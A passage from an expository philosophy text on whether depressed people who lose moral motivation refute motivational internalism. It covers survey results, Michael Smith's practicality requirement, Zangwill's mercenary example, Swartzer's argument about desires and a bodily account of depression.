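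In most of the new scenarios, she chooses between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but does not have "even the slightest impulse or desire" to take it. The left phone costs her nothing extra, so self-interest cannot be outweighing a weak moral motive. The researchers recruited most participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave different groups different explanations of her indifference.

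| Description of the woman | Said she "understands" it is wrong | Said she "believes" it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% of 43 | 70% of 40 |
| Lacks compassion and empathy | 76% of 83 | 46% of 79 |
| No explanation | 55% of 42 | 36% of 36 |
| Uses moral words only as most people do | 51% of 77 | 45% of 88 |

The listless woman is the closest to Eve, and 70% said she believes it is wrong not to take the left phone. In another scenario, the woman struggled with her conscience before choosing a phone in the colour she preferred, and 80% said she had this belief. With groups this small, the difference was not statistically significant. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people expect moral judgments to come with motivation but make an exception when something explains why it is missing. They think this fits some weaker forms of internalism best.

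The last row of the table tests Hare's reading. Almost half the participants said that the woman believes it is wrong even when she was only classifying acts as other people do, so people who attribute a belief to her do not always mean that it is her own moral view. When the researchers asked whether she *herself thinks* it is wrong, only 20% of 75 participants said yes. They did not ask this about the listless woman, though it would have been the most useful question about someone like Eve. Still, if participants had thought the listless woman was merely echoing other people, one would expect the share who said she believes it is wrong to be closer to 45% than to 70%.

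These answers are some evidence against simple internalism as a claim about what moral words mean, since most participants attributed the belief to a listless woman with no motivation. They are not evidence that any depressed person is in this condition, because the researchers stipulated that she had no motivation. It is also unclear why 30% of participants said she does not believe it. Some may have thought that a belief without any motivation is a contradiction, while others may have guessed that someone so indifferent had changed her mind.

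## Can a weaker internalism accept the depressed agent?

Michael Smith accepts that depressed people can judge an act right and have no motivation to do it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), quoted by Bromwich in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, he calls such depressions "a fact of ordinary moral experience". He therefore gives up simple internalism and defends the practicality requirement, on which anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. According to Strandberg in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (2024), the kinds of irrationality Smith has in mind also include weakness of will, apathy, addiction and compulsion. Smith also uses depression to argue that a moral judgment cannot be a single state that is both a belief and a desire.

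### Why depression counts as irrationality

Smith's explanation starts from an analysis of rightness. Roughly, an act is right if we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational, and it is the kind of act morality is about. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, can imagine her options properly, and has coherent and unified desires. Smith thinks all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, so what is right does not depend on what anyone happens to want.

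In May, Anna still judges that she ought to visit her friend but has no motivation to go. On Smith's analysis, she believes that she would want herself to go if she were fully rational. In March she had the same belief and also wanted to go. Smith compares two people who share such a belief when only one has the matching desire, and argues that the one with the desire has the more coherent mind, even if the belief is false. Anna's mind is less coherent in May because she lacks a desire that she thinks she would have if her desires were in good order. Smith means this incoherence when he calls her irrational, and he need not blame her for it.

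Smith thinks of the fully rational self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. He imagines someone who has just lost a humiliating game of squash and badly wants to hit his opponent with the racket. The loser's fully rational self would be calm enough to walk over and shake hands, but would want the loser himself to leave the court. Similarly, a fully rational Anna would presumably not be depressed, and she might want the depressed Anna to telephone her friend or see a doctor. So Anna's lack of desire to visit is incoherent only if she believes that visiting is right for her as she is now. If she thinks only that a healthy person in her place ought to go, she can lack the desire without incoherence.

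Other internalists, as Faraci and McPherson explain, claim only that moral judgments necessarily motivate psychologically normal people, a group that excludes depressed people. Still others link moral judgment to motivation at the level of a community, so one member can make moral judgments without being motivated by them if such judgments generally motivate the others.

### Is the practicality requirement trivial?

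If "practically irrational" just meant "in some condition that stops moral judgments from motivating", the practicality requirement would be true whatever people were like. Björklund and colleagues describe this as a challenge for conditional internalism in general. Faraci and McPherson think internalists can meet it by defining rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. We can recognise incoherence without mentioning morality, as when someone believes both a claim and its negation. They add that a depressed person also struggles to do what he thinks he would like or what he thinks would make him feel better. His motivation fails to match his judgments in general, not only his moral ones, which makes it more plausible that his rationality is impaired.

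Strandberg doubts that Smith has identified the right kind of incoherence. Smith's definition of full rationality requires a person's desires to cohere with one another, but Anna's desires are out of line with her belief. Strandberg finds no clear account in Smith of how a belief can cohere with a desire. The two standards can also conflict. Suppose Anna's belief is mistaken, and her fully rational self would want her to stay away because her friend needs to sleep. If Anna comes to want to visit, her desires will fit her belief better but will be further from those she would have if she were fully rational.

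This conflict alone does not seem very damaging, because standards for belief can conflict in a similar way. Someone with misleading evidence may have to choose between following the evidence and believing the truth. A more serious worry is that separating the two standards threatens to make the requirement trivial again. In Strandberg's reconstruction, the requirement is roughly that if Anna wants whatever she believes she would want if her desires were coherent, and she believes she would then want to go, she wants to go. Nobody would deny this, because the first condition already assumes the link between her belief and her desire.

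Someone could deny that a person who fails to meet the proviso is irrational. Smith argues that such a person is irrational mainly by comparing the two people. The comparison is persuasive for Anna, who would probably agree that something is wrong with her, but less so for someone who doesn't care what an idealised version of herself would want. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) rejects an earlier assumption in the argument, that we have reason to do what we would want to do if we were fully rational.

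Smith (2024) has since proposed, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, a norm that links feeling to action. Someone who is disposed to be pleased when she imagines a state of affairs should also be disposed to act when she believes she can bring it about. By this norm, a depressed woman who is still pleased when she imagines her friend's pleasure but has no inclination to visit is incoherent. However, depression often takes away pleasure as well as motivation. A woman who has lost both would satisfy the norm, so it would not explain why she is irrational.

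In the same article, Smith allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he assumed in 1994. This makes it harder to apply the practicality requirement to everyone. If Anna thinks that "right" means "commanded by God", she can judge the visit right without believing anything about what she would want if she were fully rational. Smith would then need some other reason to call her incoherent.

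### Does it still exclude the amoralist?

The amoralist makes moral judgments, is unmoved by them, and is neither depressed nor irrational. The practicality requirement implies that no such person can exist. In a remark that Bromwich quotes, Smith says that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail". He therefore has to accept the depressed agent without accepting the amoralist.

Smith took up this problem when he reviewed Alfred Mele's paper on listlessness. Smith (1997) distinguishes three claims about a person who believes that it is right to do something:

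1. She is motivated to do it.
2. If she is rational, she is motivated to do it.
3. Even if she is rational, she may be motivated to do it, indifferent to it or averse to it.

Claim 1 is simple internalism, Claim 2 is in effect the practicality requirement, and Claim 3 is a form of externalism. Mele used his example of the depressed woman on an imaginary planet against Claim 1. Smith imagined a second planet just like it, except that the woman is not depressed and the psychologists' tests suggest that she is completely rational. Every defence of Claim 2 he could think of was one that Mele had already rejected as a defence of Claim 1. He concluded that if Mele's example refutes Claim 1, the second example refutes Claim 2. He therefore advised caution to anyone who wanted to use Mele's argument and keep Claim 2.

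The two examples are not equally convincing, though. Readers know from ordinary life that depression can remove motivation, but they have no comparable reason to think that the woman in Smith's copy is rational. Whether she is rational depends on whether indifference to one's own moral beliefs is irrational, which is the point at issue. An internalist can say something similar about Mele's tests for moral belief, but Smith's view does not depend on those tests. Smith accepts that depressed people can lose their moral motivation because he can explain what has gone wrong with them, and he does not have to accept every example that passes the tests.

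Smith also objects to the general desire to be moral that motivates people on Mele's planet. Defenders of Claim 1 think that a moral belief is itself a desire to act, and defenders of Claim 2 think that it rationally causes one. On either view, a healthy person doesn't need the general desire, so both groups should reject the example even before the woman becomes depressed. An internalist can still deny that beliefs that need this desire in order to motivate are moral beliefs, although Mele's other planet, Y, where people inherit the desire, makes such a population easier to imagine. The objection is weaker against the case of Eve, who could have lost her motivation regardless of what had moved her to help her uncle before the crash.

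In *The Moral Problem*, Smith also objected that a general desire to do what is right is the wrong motive for a good person. As Faraci and McPherson explain, he thinks that a good person who judges that she ought to help you should be moved by your need, not simply by a desire to do what she ought. They reply that externalists need not rely on a single general desire. Most people have several motives that tend to agree with their moral judgments, including kindness, respect and concern for particular people. In March, Anna might have wanted to visit because she was fond of her friend. Depression would have to weaken all these motives together to leave her unmoved, but the general apathy Stocker describes could do that.

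In *The indifference argument*, Nick Zangwill (2006) thinks externalists should stop using depression as their example. He agrees that depression refutes simple internalism, but thinks it does not threaten a version that applies only to rational people, because depressed people are obviously irrational. He prefers the example of a mercenary he met on holiday, who was cheerful, articulate and in control of himself. The mercenary insisted that his work really was wrong, not merely what people call "wrong", but he was not very concerned.

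Zangwill sees no reason to call the mercenary irrational, since the man pursues his own ends effectively. One could define a further kind of rationality that requires people to respond to their moral judgments, but the mercenary would be just as indifferent to that. Zangwill thinks the best explanation is the one the mercenary himself would give, that he cares less about morality than other people do.

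An internalist can reply that a standard of rationality still applies to people who are indifferent to it. Someone who does not mind contradicting himself is still inconsistent. Zangwill would answer that calling the mercenary irrational does not explain why he is so unmoved. A more basic problem with using the example against Smith is that Zangwill describes the mercenary's moral desires as unusually weak, not absent, because he is mainly arguing against the idea that motivation must be proportional to moral belief. The practicality requirement demands only *some* motivation, so a rational mercenary with a little moral concern is compatible with it.

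Bromwich argues that internalists do not need to weaken their view. She thinks externalists assume that the amoralist understands moral judgments because he applies words such as "right" to the same acts as everyone else. Adapting an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, she describes Albert, who reliably applies the word "sofa" to sofas but does not understand what a sofa is. He believes that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them.

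This example shows that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it, but it gives us no reason to think that the mercenary misunderstands "wrong", because he has no strange theory of wrongness like Albert's theory of sofas. Smith also cannot exclude the amoralist simply by saying that anyone who understands a moral judgment is motivated by it. If that were true, Anna would have stopped understanding "ought" between March and May, but Smith accepts that depressed people still make moral judgments.

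### Are moral judgments besires?

If moral judgments were besires, Anna's belief that she ought to visit her friend would also be her desire to visit. Smith argues that this cannot be right, because someone can always have the belief-like state without the desire-like one. Depression looks like a familiar example. If Anna's belief can survive the loss of her desire, the two must be separate states.

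Swartzer argues that Smith's inference depends on a general test, which he calls modal separability. According to the test, if a person can be in some state of mind without being motivated to act accordingly, that state is never the ultimate source of motivation, even when the person is motivated. In May, Anna judges that she ought to go but has no motivation, so something other than her judgment must have been the source of her motivation in March. A Humean will say it was a desire.

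Swartzer replies that desires fail the same test, and he cites two people with depression. Caitlin Davies, who described her depression in the 2010 television series *This Emotional Life*, wanted to go outside and be with her friends. "It doesn't matter how much you want to, you can't," she said. Russell Goddard feared that the emotion of his son's wedding would set off his depression, so he had electroshock therapy beforehand, although he had always hated the idea. On the day, he could not get out of bed, which he said "broke my heart."

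On Swartzer's reading, Davies and Goddard still had strong desires but no motivation to act on them. If this is possible, the modal separability test implies that desires are not ultimate sources of motivation either, which contradicts the Humean theory. Humeans therefore cannot use the test to show that moral judgments never motivate by themselves while ignoring it for desires.

A Humean could insist that desires always motivate, so if Goddard had no motivation to attend his son's wedding, he did not really want to. Swartzer thinks this has unacceptable consequences. We would normally explain a father's motivation to attend by his care for his son's happiness and his desire to support him. If such attitudes always motivate, Goddard did not have them that day, and perhaps did not even love his son. Internalists could likewise insist that moral judgments always motivate and that Eve no longer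 makes them. Humeans could also reply that Goddard's motivation was too faint to notice, and internalists could say the same about Eve's.

Mele has a different answer, developed for the case of a jogger who seems to want to run another lap but is too tired to try. He says that people can desire to do something only if they are not convinced that they would fail. If the jogger is sure that she would not finish the lap, she only *wishes* she could run it. Depressed people may also be convinced that they will fail. In experiments on learned helplessness, dogs that had learned they could not escape electric shocks sometimes stopped trying even when escape was possible. But Swartzer points out that if an expectation of failure explains why depressed people are not motivated, it can also explain why their moral judgments do not motivate them. Their lack of motivation would then no longer show that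 moral judgments are not sources of motivation.

Swartzer also doubts Mele's distinction between wishes and desires. He imagines Marty, who is sure that time travel is impossible but wishes he could go back in time. Marty then hears that someone may have built a time machine, and begins to think there is a small chance it works. On Mele's view, he can now desire to go back. It would be odd if this slight change in his beliefs had created a new desire, so he probably had the desire all along.

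Humeans could also give up modal separability and say that depression prevents desires from having their usual effects. Faraci and McPherson give the example of a fragile vase packed in a box, which is still fragile although the packing protects it. Goddard's desire to attend the wedding might likewise have been a source of motivation that his depression blocked. But Faraci and McPherson use the example to suggest that depression could block the motivational force of *moral judgments*. If it can, a moral judgment could be a besire and still sometimes fail to motivate.

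Swartzer argues only that depression does not support the combination of externalism and the Humean theory. His argument does not show that the Humean theory is false, but it does not need to. The two reports can also be read another way. Davies says that she lacks motivation, but she also says that she can't move, which suggests that she may be motivated but unable to act.

If Swartzer's reading is right, it is also a problem for Smith's explanation of why depressed people are irrational. Suppose that Goddard believed he ought to attend the wedding and wanted to attend, but had no motivation to do so. His desire would match his belief, so he would lack the incoherence that Smith finds in people like Anna. Zangwill describes a depressed person as someone who has desires "that he cannot be bothered to pursue", but this hardly fits a man who went through electroshock therapy so that he could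 attend. Smith would probably say that Goddard was motivated but unable to act, because Smith holds that anyone with a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it is motivated. Goddard would then be no counterexample to internalism or to the Humean theory.

### The depressed body

Benedict Smith's *Depression and Motivation* gives a bodily account of lost motivation. It draws on Thomas Fuchs, who observes that we normally act through our bodies without paying attention to them. In depression the body becomes heavy and gets in the way, and the person's surroundings no longer seem to offer her things to do. One person with depression wrote in a questionnaire that "everything feels 1000 times harder to do", including getting out of bed and holding a cup of tea.

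This account could help with a dilemma that Benedict Smith takes from John Roberts. Humeans can say that depressed people do not act because they have lost their desires. But Roberts thinks that valuing something involves desiring it, so Humeans then cannot explain why depressed people still value things. Those who think that moral beliefs motivate by themselves can explain why depressed people keep their values, but not why they do nothing. If the change is in their bodies, depressed people could keep both their beliefs and their desires and still do nothing.

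However, such a person may not have lost her motivation. Someone who finds a cup of tea hard to hold may want the tea as much as ever and fail to drink it only because of the effort. Benedict Smith also quotes the philosopher Iain Law, whose experience of depression was different. To Law, replying to an email looked far harder than it was, or he saw himself as not up to it. He says that in his case "desire has not come apart from belief". Law could still have judged that he ought to reply, as Stocker's description requires, but his belief about how hard it would be may explain his failure better than a missing desire would.
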